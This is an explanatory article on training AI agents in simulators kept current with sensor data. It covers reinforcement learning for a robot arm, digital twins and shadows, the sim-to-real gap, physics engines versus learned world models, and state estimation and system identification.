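# Training AI agents in simulators updated from live sensor data

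## What a sensor-fed simulator is and why agents are trained in one

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and receives the result. It can learn a task by attempting it thousands of times, and most of those attempts usually take place in a simulator, a program that computes what would happen next if the agent took a given action. A sensor-fed simulator copies one real system, such as a robot and its workbench or an electricity grid, and readings from that system keep the copy current. Engineers often call it a digital twin. Robots are the main case, but language models that operate software also train in simulators, which imitate software tools instead of physics.

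### Learning by trial and error

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward after every action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. An experiment at Queen's University Belfast is a small but complete example. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*, taught a robot arm to reach a cube on a table without hitting a box in the way.

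The state is the condition of the arm and its surroundings at one instant. Sun and colleagues reduce it to the time step, the position of the cube, the position and velocity of the arm's tip, the size of the box, and the two points at which arm and box come closest. An observation is the part of the state the agent can see. In a simulator, the agent can observe the whole state, because the program can read every position from memory. On a real table, the positions have to be estimated from camera images, with some error, and the images don't show the friction in a joint.

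Each action in this task consists of four numbers. Three move the tip along the x, y and z axes, by at most about 4.2 cm per axis per step, and the fourth is a gripper command that the task does not need. An attempt lasts up to 50 steps, or about five seconds.

The reward for each step is 500 points per metre of progress towards the cube, minus 10 points if the arm is within 10 cm of the box and another 10 if it is within 10 cm of the wall. A step that brings the tip 3 cm closer earns 15 points in open space and 5 points beside the box, but loses 5 points beside both the box and the wall. Each proximity penalty therefore cancels out 2 cm of progress. Collisions are allowed, but contact brings a further penalty at every remaining step of the attempt.

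The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in this case a neural network with two layers of 256 units. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards over a whole attempt, and it counts later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.99 in the Belfast experiment, so a reward fifty steps away still counts for about 61 per cent of its value. This matters when an obstacle is in the way, because going around the box means briefly moving away from the cube, which loses points at once and recovers them later. With γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps away would count for about a thousandth of its value, and the later gain would hardly ever outweigh the immediate loss.

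At first, the network's choices are close to random. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation at each step. One network, the critic, learns from these records to predict the discounted total reward that will follow an action. A second network, the actor, is the policy itself, and it shifts towards actions with high predictions. The algorithm also gives a bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random, so the agent keeps trying alternatives after it finds one route that works.

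### Why not practise on the real arm

Sun and colleagues' agent took 1.029 million steps to learn the first version of its task, which used a small box. At ten steps a second, a real arm would need almost 29 hours of uninterrupted movement for that, and somebody would have to move the cube and the box to new random positions after each of some 20,000 attempts. When the team swapped in a larger box and let the agent relearn by trial and error alone, a gripper finger touched the wall or the box in an average of 422 out of 3,000 attempts. Those collisions were harmless in the simulator, but a real arm would have hit something each time, and arms of this type are meant to work next to people.

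*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), adds that real trials are hard to repeat exactly and depend on expensive hardware and human attendants. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time, though the speed-up varies a good deal. In Belfast, relearning took 150,000 steps, which would be a little over four hours of arm movement, and each timed run lasted about two hours with four runs sharing one graphics card. That team benefited more from improved safety and reduced labour than from speed.

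Another reason to simulate is to train agents on rare events, though a simulator produces only the ones somebody thought to include. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, give the example of CARLA, a driving simulator from which researchers generated labelled images of fire hydrants and crosswalks, which are scarce in collections of street photographs. But Liu and David also warn that simulated data often lacks the noise and rare events of the real world. Events that nobody foresaw are missing from the training, just as they would be from a short run of real trials.

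### Models, shadows and twins

An ordinary simulator need not represent a specific machine. PyBullet, the physics software behind the Belfast experiment, can compute the motion of many different arms on many different tables. Engineers can write a simulator from physical laws or have a program learn it from recorded data, in which case it is called a world model. Either kind can be tied to a real system. Simulators that represent a specific machine are commonly classified by how data travels between the two. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) describes three classes, taken from Kritzinger and colleagues. People update a digital model by hand. A digital shadow receives data from the physical system automatically but cannot automatically control it. A digital twin exchanges data with the system automatically in both directions, so it can also control the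 system.

*Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) illustrates the lower two levels with a car. The design drawing on an engineer's computer is a digital model, and the dashboard display of speed and mileage is a digital shadow. Some systems are deliberately kept as shadows. According to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), one-way data flow is typical of nuclear facilities that are isolated to protect them from cyberattack. The Belfast system is a twin by the strict test because camera data goes in and joint commands come out.

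Few people apply the strict test. Liu and David remark that shadows are often "generously labeled" as twins, and that "digital twin" has become an umbrella term that can even include digital models. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) opts for a shadow because security concerns make automatic control of the system highly unlikely, but it still uses the word "twin". The National Academies' definition, in *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), is also less strict. It treats two-way interaction as central but requires the twin to inform decisions, which a person can make. Liu and David describe two such arrangements. In a human-supervised twin, the software could control the machine but lacks permission. A human-actuated twin has no means of control and issues work orders for people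 to carry out.

An agent learns from simulated consequences, so it can practise just as well on a digital shadow, which only receives data from the real system, as on a strict digital twin, which can also send commands back. Sending commands becomes important when someone wants to carry out what the agent has learned. For this subject, it is therefore more useful to define "digital twin" broadly, as a simulator of one particular real system that is kept up to date with data from that system, whether or not it can send commands back.

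The idea predates its use in training agents. Liu and David trace it to NASA's Apollo programme in the 1960s and its "living models", simulators that took in data from a spacecraft to assess its health. Grieves (2019), in *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems*, says he first presented the concept at a manufacturing forum in October 2002. He wanted a digital counterpart from which users could learn at least as much about a product as they could by having it in front of them. He called it the Mirrored Spaces Model, then the Information Mirroring Model, and finally adopted "digital twin", a name coined by John Vickers of NASA. In an early formal definition, a 2010 NASA roadmap described the digital twin of a flying vehicle as a simulation that combines physical models, sensor updates and the fleet's history to mirror that vehicle's life.

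### What "live" can mean

Descriptions of these systems often call the simulator live or synchronized, and the words cover three different arrangements.

In the first kind of simulator, real data enters once, when the engineers build or calibrate it. *TwinRL* (2026) describes a digital twin for robot manipulation that starts from a smartphone video scan taking about a minute. Such a simulator can be very accurate on the day of the scan, but it does not update if someone later moves the table.

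In the second arrangement, the engineers recalibrate the simulator at intervals. Liu and David's framework for training agents with digital twins lets the twin collect fresh data on a schedule or when the agent or an operator requests it. In the third arrangement, the simulator updates continuously. *SyncTwin* (2026) keeps a simulated scene matched to a depth camera's live data while a robot arm replans its movement ten times a second.

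By Grieves's criterion, a twin needs to synchronize often enough that whoever uses it has current information, which does not have to mean in real time. A box on a workbench can move in a second and a joint wears over months, so sensible update intervals can differ by orders of magnitude within one simulator. A simulator can therefore be "live" for some quantities and not for others. The Belfast twin's camera tracks the cube and the box in real time, but the twin converts pixels to positions on the table using a single calibration against the four corners of the workspace. Sun and colleagues note that someone would have to redo this calibration if the camera moved.

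Updates can change the simulator's state or its properties. The state is where things are now, such as the positions of a box and a robot arm, and working it out from noisy readings is called state estimation. Properties such as friction, mass and motor strength stay fixed or drift slowly, and engineers infer them from recorded behaviour, a process called system identification. A camera that reports the position and height of a box helps with state estimation but contributes little to system identification, so even a perfect stream of images won't correct simulated joints that have too little friction.

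Neither kind of update changes the policy, so an agent can seem to have adapted to a change in the room when only the simulator has. Sun and colleagues' policy takes the cube's position as an input, so the agent always has the current value. Yet when they moved the cube by about 19 cm in the simulator and left the large box in place, each of six policies that had relearned the task for that box failed in all 100 test attempts. Only more training could help, and how much it helped depended on the scene. After relearning by trial and error alone, the agent reached the moved cube in 67 per cent of test attempts, averaged over six runs. In another altered scene, where a pillar stood across the usual path, the figure was zero.

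### The sim-to-real gap

Those percentages all come from the simulator. What anyone planning to use the arm needs to know is how far they hold on a real table, and the sim-to-real gap puts a number on that. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define it for a given policy as

G = score in simulation − score in reality,

where both scores use the same measure, applied in the same way. Suppose a policy reaches the cube in 95 of 100 simulated attempts and in 70 of 100 real ones. Its gap is 25 percentage points. A positive G means that the simulation was too optimistic about the policy, a negative one that it was too pessimistic. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) adopts the same definition for agents built on large pretrained models, the kind behind chatbots.

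The terminology is not settled. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the differences between the simulator and the real world, such as wrong friction or cleaner images, and "performance gap" for the absolute difference in a policy's scores. The distinction is useful because a policy can perform equally well in both even if the simulator gets many details wrong, as long as the policy doesn't depend on those details. Using the absolute value is harder to defend, because the sign shows whether a robot arm did better or worse than predicted, and an arm that does worse may hit somebody.

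G should also be reported alongside the real score. Aljalbout and colleagues define the objective as finding the policy with the smallest performance gap. Taken literally, an arm that never moves would meet this objective, because it fails identically in simulation and in reality. The agent in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control connected devices, is at the other extreme. After training in simulation, it failed almost completely in both of the test systems that involved real-world conditions, scoring below 0.03 on the benchmark's normalised scale. Nobody could have predicted this from its simulated score. Measuring G requires trials on the real system, which simulation was supposed to avoid, though far fewer than training would need.

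### The order of the work

To train an agent this way, a team first chooses a simulator whose errors it can accept. It connects the simulator to the sensors and decides which quantities to update and how often. It trains the policy, then tests whether it scores as well on the real machine as in simulation. A person then approves either each action or the policy that will choose the actions, and the team releases whichever was approved to the hardware.

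Real systems repeat these steps and sometimes skip one. In the Belfast system, the virtual arm makes each attempt before the physical arm does, in a preview of one or two seconds. If the virtual arm reaches the cube without a collision, the software sends the joint commands to the physical arm. If not, the camera updates the simulated scene, an operator demonstrates a better route in virtual reality, and training resumes until a preview succeeds.

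## Choosing between a physics engine, a learned world model and a mixture

Sun and colleagues trained their arm in PyBullet, a physics engine, which computes motion from Newton's laws. That was the obvious choice for a rigid arm, a cube and a box. Towel folding would have been much harder to set up, because someone would first have to describe in numbers how the towel bends and creases. A team can avoid this by training a neural network on recordings of real towels. It can also mix methods, for example by using a physics engine for motion and a scanned room for the images. Each kind of simulator makes different errors, and these matter more for training an agent than how realistic the images look.

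### Computing motion from physical laws

A physics engine stores the position and velocity of every body and joint. At each time step, often a few thousandths of a second long, it adds up the forces, converts them into accelerations and moves everything forward. For a robot with joint positions q and velocities v, a simple version of the calculation is

v′ = v + h M⁻¹(τ − c + Jᵀλ)

q′ = q + h v′

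Here h is the length of the step, M describes the masses and their distribution, τ stands for the motor forces, and c combines gravity and the effects of rotation. The contact forces are λ, and Jᵀ converts them into forces on the joints.

Contact is the difficult part to simulate. The engine first finds the surfaces that touch, then searches for forces that obey a few rules at every contact point. Surfaces can push but not pull, and only while they touch. Friction can't exceed the pressing force multiplied by a friction coefficient, μ. Pressing on one corner of a box changes the forces at the other corners, so the engine has to solve for all of them together, and in practice it only approximates the solution.

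A small error in the friction coefficient μ can change whether a push moves an object. Suppose a one-kilogram box stands on a table with a μ of 0.5. Friction can resist a push of up to 4.9 newtons, so a gripper pushing with 4.5 newtons won't move the box. If the engineers set μ to 0.4 in the simulator, the limit falls to 3.9 newtons, and the same push slides the simulated box 29 cm in the first second. An agent trained there would learn pushes that are too weak to move the real box.

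A physics engine needs no recordings of the task, but it needs shapes, masses, friction coefficients and motor strengths. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) notes that the shape, weight and friction of objects may be uncertain, cameras and robots can differ from their specifications, and cables and packaging deform in ways that simple models don't capture. To simulate cloth and fluids, the engine has to divide the material into thousands of small pieces, which is slow. For cloth, it also needs stiffness values that nobody has measured for the particular piece of cloth. *The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) still calls physics-based methods indispensable, but argues that analytical models alone reach practical limits as robots become more complex.

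The main advantage of a physics engine for a simulator tied to sensors is that it stores each physical quantity as a named variable, which can be updated directly. If a camera shows that a box has moved 5 cm, the software overwrites the box's position, and if someone measures the friction, an engineer changes one number. Engines are also fast, at least for rigid objects.

### Drawing a scanned scene over the engine

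The physics engine outputs a list of positions, but many robot policies take camera images as input, so the simulator also has to draw the scene. Hand-built graphics rarely look like one particular laboratory. 3D Gaussian splatting produces a much closer likeness by reconstructing the scene from photographs. It represents the scene as a very large number of soft-edged ellipsoids, each with a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing angle.

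To draw an image, the program projects every ellipsoid onto the picture as a blurred ellipse, sorts the ellipses by distance and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

where c is the colour of an ellipsoid and α its opacity at that pixel. If a red ellipsoid with an opacity of 0.6 lies in front of a blue one with an opacity of 0.5, the pixel takes 60 per cent of its colour from the red one, 20 per cent from the blue one and the remaining 20 per cent from whatever lies behind. To fit the ellipsoids to a real room, the program draws the room from each position where somebody took a photograph, compares the two pictures and adjusts the ellipsoids slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this thousands of times.

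Nothing in the result is solid, so a simulated gripper would pass straight through the table. Engineers therefore give each object an invisible solid shape, let a physics engine compute how the shapes move, and move the ellipsoids with them. This mixture is still easy to update, because a new position for the box can be entered directly into the engine. The images are more convincing, but all the engine's errors in friction and contact remain.

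The scan adds its own limits. The colours of the ellipsoids include the lighting at the time of the scan, so switching off a lamp makes the scene out of date unless the team adds a method for relighting it. A new object needs a new scan. Views from places that no camera visited are poor because the recording contains no images of the surfaces seen only from there. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, says that splatted street scenes break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, though it was promoting its own alternative.

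### Learning to predict the next moment

That alternative is a world model. From a present state s and an action a, its neural network produces a next state

s′ ~ p(· | s, a)

where the symbol ~ means that s′ is a sample from a range of possible outcomes. Some models leave out the sampling and give a single prediction. In either case, a training example consists of what the sensors recorded, what the robot did, and what the sensors recorded next. Training adjusts the network until its predictions come close to the recorded outcome.

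*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned world model trained on a small scale. The model, 3D World Simulator, learned each of six tasks for a two-armed robot from about 200 recorded episodes, or two hours of data. Stereo cameras produce a cloud of coloured points. One network compresses the cloud into a grid of 32 × 16 × 32 cells, with eight numbers per cell, covering a workspace about half a metre wide. A second network takes the five latest grids and the robot's action and predicts the next grid. A decoder then turns the prediction back into points with Gaussian ellipsoids attached, so the software can draw the scene from any camera position. Readings from fingertip touch sensors appear as points in the same space.

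For a longer rollout, the model's prediction becomes its next input, and small errors build up. A network that has only practised single steps on clean recordings has had no training on its own slightly wrong output. Wang and colleagues therefore train on chains of K predictions, which they lengthen as training goes on, with the loss

L = (1/K) Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖²

Here ẑ is the predicted grid, z is the recorded grid and γ is 0.95, so an error ten steps ahead counts about 63 per cent as much as an error at the first step. Training also adds noise to the earlier grids so that the network learns to cope with imperfect input. Over rollouts of 200 steps, the average error in the shape and position of objects was 11.5 on the paper's measure, compared with 16 to 25 for the six other models tested.

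A model of this sort covers only the task it has recordings of. The other approach is to learn general physics from a huge amount of video and then adapt the model to a robot. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang et al., 2026) uses 44,711 hours of first-person video of people handling objects. The video has no record of the actions, so a separate network is trained to infer them. This network compresses the change between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers, then has to reconstruct the second frame from only the first frame and those numbers. Because 32 numbers can't hold the whole picture, they come to describe the movement. DreamDojo trains first on the video, using these numbers in place of actions, and then on a smaller set of recordings from the target robot with its real motor commands.

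*Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes an even broader family of models that handle text, images, video, sound and actions together. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, the largest part of Cosmos 3's training used about 767 million images and 348 million videos, but only 8 million samples with actions. As a robot simulator, Cosmos 3 predicts the next 16 frames from one camera image and 16 actions.

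For driving, Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates 3D environments a user can move around in. After further training, the model also generates simulated readings from lidar, the laser distance sensor on Waymo's cars. Engineers can steer the simulated car along a new route, rearrange the traffic or describe the weather in words. Waymo shows scenes with a tornado and an elephant, which its fleet could hardly have recorded often enough to be useful. The lack of recordings would also make it very difficult to check whether the simulated elephant moves as a real one would when a car approaches.

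### What learned models get wrong

A physics engine keeps an object in its list even when the object is out of sight, whereas a video model has only the frames it receives. The first, slower version of DreamDojo starts each prediction from a single frame, so if a hand covers an object in that frame, the model has no information about what is underneath and may draw something else when the hand moves away. A faster version uses 12 frames and can recover hidden objects. According to *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*, Genie 3 is also better than its predecessors at keeping objects in place when a user moves away and looks back.

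Developers often describe long rollouts as stable, which can be misleading because video can stay coherent without staying close to what really happened. Gao and colleagues report that the faster DreamDojo runs for more than a minute without degradation, and the picture does stay coherent for that long. But their pixel-by-pixel comparison with one-minute recordings gives 13.1 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 22 per cent of the full brightness range. The same calculation gives about 9 per cent in a test with much shorter videos of other scenes. Pixel comparisons are harsh, since an object drawn slightly to one side counts as wrong twice, but the model clearly doesn't predict the full minute accurately.

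For training, the most serious problem with a learned world model is a weak response to actions. Robot recordings mostly show experts succeeding. If nearly every recording of a hand near a cup ends with the cup lifted, a network can predict a lifted cup from the image alone, regardless of the action. Gao and colleagues tested for this with actions absent from ordinary robot data, such as reaching for an object and missing. Matching each group of four actions to the frames it affects, instead of supplying the whole sequence at once, noticeably improved the predictions. DreamDojo still predicts slaps and fast waves poorly. Robots also often have higher success rates in it than in reality, which the team attributes to the model's difficulty generating subtle failures.

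Training a world model on more recordings of failure helps it predict failures. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) gives the example of a robot closing a ziplock bag. A world model trained only on demonstrations could miss the moment when the gripper lost hold of the slider, but it predicted the result more accurately after further training on the robot's own attempts. Anyone who collects data for a world model should therefore keep the failed attempts. An agent in training will fail often, and if the simulator wrongly predicts success, the agent can learn to exploit that error.

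### Speed and fresh sensor data

Learned models are still slower than physics engines, but the gap has narrowed. Video models like DreamDojo start from random noise and remove it over repeated passes. The original DreamDojo needs 35 passes and runs at 2.7 frames a second. Gao and colleagues trained a copy that needs only four, which raises the speed to 10.8 frames a second on one high-end graphics processor. 3D World Simulator predicts each step in a single pass and reaches 50 steps a second on a consumer graphics card.

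The Belfast agent trained for 1.029 million steps. At one frame per step, a single copy of DreamDojo would need about 26 hours, only slightly less than the 29 hours of movement for the real arm. 3D World Simulator would need just under six. A team can buy more processors and run copies in parallel, but both systems lack most of the large speed advantage that physics engines have over reality.

A learned world model is easy to update with the current state of a scene but hard to update with physical properties such as friction or weight. It takes images as input, so a rollout can start from what the robot's cameras show now, and nobody has to identify the objects first. But no single number inside the network represents the friction of the table, so if somebody waxes it, the team has to record new examples and train again. Fully training 3D World Simulator takes about 16 hours on one graphics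 card for each of its two main networks. Adapting DreamDojo to a robot uses 128 high-end processors by default.

### Which of them have trained a working robot

The clearest test on hardware comes from 3D World Simulator. For each of three tasks, Wang and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations on the real robot and another 100 inside the world model. They trained four kinds of policy by imitation learning, which copies demonstrations instead of searching for reward, and tested them on the real robot. Averaged over the four kinds, policies trained only on simulated data performed about as well as those trained on real data. At fitting a plug into a socket largely hidden from the camera, policies trained with simulated touch data did much better than those trained on real images alone.

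This is a good result, with some qualifications. The experiment shows that a world model can supply useful images from a camera position it never had in training, but it doesn't show a saving in real data, because the model had learned from about 200 real episodes per task, twice as many as the real-data policies received. The bar for success was also fairly low in cloth folding and in pushing a T-shaped block, where the overlap between the final outline and the target had to be just over 60 per cent of their combined area. Finally, imitation keeps a policy close to what the demonstrators did, where the model has the most data, whereas reinforcement learning would push the arms into positions the training data doesn't cover. On the project's web page, Wang and colleagues warn that the cloth will look strange if visitors move the arms to such positions.

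Dreamer 4 used reinforcement learning inside a world model, though for a computer game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained the model on recordings of people playing Minecraft. The recordings total 2,500 hours, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since revised). The team then trained a policy to copy the players and a second output to predict rewards. Finally, they froze the world model and improved the policy using only simulated rollouts, with a penalty for straying too far from the players' behaviour. The resulting agent obtained diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the game itself. Minecraft has fixed rules and no mechanical wear, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on robots. Hafner and colleagues also judged, before Waymo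 announced its adaptation, that models such as Genie 3 still struggled with the precise physics of object interactions.

World Labs makes the boldest claim, that policies trained entirely in its simulations transfer directly to several kinds of robot and work reliably for hours, with "zero real-world training data". Its system reconstructs a real task as an interactive simulation, combining generated scenery with robot simulation, and then varies the objects, lighting and physics. But the reconstruction starts from a capture of the real robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task, so "zero" applies only to the later training of the policy. The technology is proprietary, and the results are the company's own.

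Work on the remaining systems has not produced this kind of evidence. Gao and colleagues used DreamDojo to help a real robot pack fruit but did not train a policy inside it. Five versions of an existing policy each proposed an action, DreamDojo predicted the outcomes, and the robot carried out the action whose predicted outcome seemed closest to completing the current step. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with picking a proposal at random. NVIDIA turned Cosmos 3 into a robot policy, which it says ranked first on RoboArena, a benchmark with real robots. But that policy learned from recordings of a real arm, and *Cosmos 3* lists generating training environments as a long-term aim. Waymo describes practice in virtual worlds as central to its work but gives no on-road results for a policy trained in its new model.

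### Matching the simulator to the task

The harm an error could do should weigh heavily in the choice. When a physics engine is wrong, an engineer can usually trace the error to a specific property, such as friction, and measure or vary it. A world model's errors can't be traced this way. They occur wherever the recordings were sparse, and finding them takes real-world trials. This favours an engine for tasks where a mistake could injure someone, even if its images are worse. A world model is probably the better choice for folding cloth, because an engine may be wrong anyway and a failed fold wastes only a few seconds.

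| Task | Available data | Cost of an error | Suitable kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm around rigid objects | Design files, measured sizes, masses and friction | High: the arm may hit somebody | Physics engine |
| The same task with a policy that relies on camera images | The same measurements and a scan of the room | High | Scanned scene over a physics engine |
| Folding cloth, or fitting a plug by touch | A few hours of recordings, failures included | Low: a spoiled attempt | World model trained for that task |
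| Choosing between proposed movements with unfamiliar objects | A pretrained model and some recordings from the robot | Low, if the robot moves slowly and can stop | Pretrained world model, used to rank the proposals |
| Driving through rare events | A large archive of drives and a pretrained video model | Very high | World model for the camera and lidar scenes, physics engine for the car's own motion, and road tests before release |

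## Keeping the simulator in step with the sensors

Overwriting a box's simulated position with the camera's reading is right only if the camera is far more accurate than the physics engine, and often it isn't. When a gripper covers half the box or the image is blurred, the engine's prediction from the box's position a tenth of a second earlier can be more accurate. Most systems therefore combine the prediction with the reading, and the result depends heavily on how much error the engineers assume in each.

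### Combining a prediction with a reading

State estimation repeats two steps. In the prediction step, the simulator advances the simulated state to the time of the next reading, and the software works out how uncertain the result is. In the correction step, the software compares the prediction with the reading and moves the simulated state part of the way towards the reading. The Kalman filter is the standard rule for deciding how far to move it.

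Suppose the simulator puts an object 40.0 cm along a table with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so the true position lies within 2 cm of that value about two times in three. The camera's reading is 43.0 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Squaring the standard deviations gives variances of 4 and 1. The gain K is the prediction's share of the total variance:

K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 40.0 + 0.8 × (43.0 − 40.0) = 42.4 cm

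new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The new standard deviation is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.9 cm. That is slightly lower than the camera's alone, so even a poor prediction improved the estimate. If the camera's standard deviation were 4 cm, the gain would drop to 4/20 = 0.2 and the estimate would move only to 40.6 cm.

The next prediction starts from 42.4 cm, and the variance grows again because the simulator isn't exact. The engineers choose how much it grows, and it's easy to choose badly. If they had trusted the simulator too much and given the first prediction a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, the gain would have been about 0.04, and the filter would have moved the simulated object by 1 mm in response to a 3 cm discrepancy.

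A real state consists of many numbers, and the filter also tracks how their errors are correlated. If a rolling ball is further along than predicted, it is probably also moving faster than predicted. The filter can therefore use position measurements from a camera to correct its estimate of the ball's velocity too.

Some systems fix the gain in advance. In *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification*, Mendez, Schena and colleagues (2026) used a simulation as a stand-in for the physical system. It modeled a current flowing past three devices that extract energy from it, roughly like a row of wind turbines. Their twin was a second simulator with part of the physics deliberately left out. Wherever a sensor's flow speed differed from the twin's, the software added a quarter of the difference to the twin's flow at that point and less further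 away. Because the stand-in was a program, the team could compare the twin with the complete true state, which nobody can do with a real wind farm, but the errors may be much larger or smaller on real equipment.

### Non-linear and very large systems

The Kalman calculation is exact only if the errors follow bell curves and the system is linear, which roughly means that doubling a cause doubles its effect. Contact between objects is not linear. For example, a box stays on a table if its centre is 1 cm inside the edge but falls if its centre is 1 cm outside. *Digital Twin AI* (2026) describes the usual extensions. An extended Kalman filter uses a straight-line approximation of the system around the current estimate, while an unscented Kalman filter runs a few carefully chosen states through the full simulator.

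Geophysical models, such as weather models, usually rely on the ensemble Kalman filter. For a model with a million variables, a table of how each variable's error relates to every other's would have a trillion entries. The ensemble filter avoids this table by running perhaps a hundred copies of the simulator from slightly different states and estimating the uncertainty from their spread. It then corrects each copy separately.

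A particle filter also runs many copies but doesn't assume a bell curve. It weights each copy by how well it predicted the reading, then duplicates copies with high weights and discards those with low ones. With the camera reading of 43.0 cm, a copy that has the object at 42 cm gets about 55 times the weight of one that has it at 40 cm. The filter can also keep two rival explanations at once. If a cube rolls behind a pillar and may have stopped on either side, a Kalman filter averages the two positions and puts the cube inside the pillar, while a particle filter keeps copies with the cube on each side until a reading rules one out.

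The number of copies a particle filter needs rises steeply with the number of unknowns, so particle filters are practical only for fairly small states. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), which describes a twin of a data centre for training control policies, bases the choice between Kalman and particle filters on how linear and complex the system is.

Methods that treat estimation and control as one mathematical problem are at an early stage. *Digital Twins* (2025) combined an ensemble Kalman filter with a controller and tested them on an inverted pendulum and two standard chaotic systems. *Online Digital Twins* (Reich, 2026) develops the theory for continuously arriving data but leaves the computational study for later.

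### Fitting friction, mass and delay

If a simulated joint has too little friction, every prediction will be off in the same way, and the filter will have to repair the result each time. System identification looks for the friction itself. Engineers record the commands they send to the robot and the movement that follows, run the same commands through the simulator, and adjust its properties until the two movements match. In symbols, they look for the properties θ that minimise

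J(θ) = average of (recorded position − simulated position with θ)²

over the whole recording.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to an industrial arm, the UR7e. The team first gave the simulated and real arms the same controller and settings, so that a difference between controllers would not be mistaken for a property of the arm. The real arm then made chirps, sweeping movements that cover a wide range of speeds. A search program fitted the simulator's values for friction, motor delay and armature (the extra inertia that a spinning motor adds to its joint). It tried a batch of values, kept the best and drew the next batch around them. Afterwards, simulated and real joint angles typically differed by less than 2 degrees.

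*Towards bridging the gap* (2025) used a procedure called PACE on three models of legged robot and found the same delay of 7.5 milliseconds on two of them. For one of those two, a single set of fitted values works for every unit, although wear and different firmware may leave small gaps.

The number of fitted properties can be much larger. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) fitted 60 on a real humanoid robot, including friction and armature for 22 joints, using only the robot's own sensors. The team left out the body's centre of mass and inertia because it had no external cameras to track the body. It then tested the fitted values on movements not used for fitting. Such tests are essential because 60 adjustable numbers can match a recording even when their values are wrong.

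The choice of training data also has a large effect on accuracy. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) fitted a motor model to the joint angles of a moving robot, without measuring torque. On new movements, its average error was as low as 7.54 milliradians, or about 0.4 degrees. A model trained on test-stand data, mostly from steady conditions, had an error of 14.20 milliradians.

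### Properties that the data cannot separate

A property is identifiable if different values of it would produce different recordings. In the earlier example, a 6-newton push accelerates a one-kilogram box with a friction coefficient of 0.5 at about 1.1 metres per second squared. The same push would give a 1.2 kg box with a coefficient of 0.4 about the same acceleration, so recordings of 6-newton pushes can't distinguish the two boxes, however many there are. A single 12-newton push can, because the lighter box would accelerate at 7.1 metres per second squared and the heavier one at 6.1.

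Delay and friction can also be confused, since both make a robot respond late. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) fits them in two stages. The team first measured the delay directly by comparing commanded and measured pressures in the robot's artificial muscles. They then held that value fixed while fitting friction and the remaining properties to the joint movements.

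Mendez and colleagues' twin had six adjustable properties, four of which describe how the flow recovers when the first device oscillates. In the first 50 recorded runs the devices received a constant command, so the first device never oscillated and those four properties had no effect on any sensor. One of them, the most effective frequency of oscillation, ranged from 0.40 to 0.55 in fits that matched the recordings almost equally well. Mendez and colleagues then used the twin to compare 16 varied patterns of commands and picked the one expected to reveal most about the least certain property. After 52 runs with varied commands, the fitted frequency was 0.399, close to the true value of 0.40. Another of the four properties was still fitted at almost twice its true value, because the chosen pattern hardly tested it.

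A policy that does its job well tends to repeat the same behavior, so ordinary operation is a poor source of data for identification. Liu and David distinguish passive observation, which yields a lot of data but little information, from active experiments, which yield less data but more information. On real machinery, experiments take up working time and may be risky, so teams usually have to limit them.

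### What the sign of the errors reveals

The difference between each sensor reading and the simulator's prediction is available without extra work. These differences scatter around zero if the simulator is right and the sensors are just noisy. If they keep the same sign, a property in the simulator probably has the wrong value.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects this automatically. The software divides each error e by the standard deviation expected of it and updates a running total:

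S ← max(0, S + e − 0.5)

After errors of +0.4, −0.9, +0.2, +0.7 and −0.6, the running total S is zero. Errors of +0.8, +1.3, +0.6, +1.1 and +1.2 then raise it to 2.5, although none of them would look alarming alone. With the alarm set at 4, a steady error of one standard deviation triggers it after about eight readings. A second total tracks negative errors.

The pattern of errors helps identify the cause. A simulated joint with too little friction runs ahead of the real one, so the error changes sign when the joint reverses. A camera knocked sideways gives the same offset in both directions. An error that grows in proportion to speed suggests a delay. Errors should be compared under similar conditions, because a friction error will average out over a back-and-forth movement.

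The filter can make a bad model look good because it corrects the simulator at every reading. Mendez and colleagues therefore used corrections only to set the twin's starting state. They then scored the twin by running it for 200 steps without corrections and comparing the results with the recorded data.

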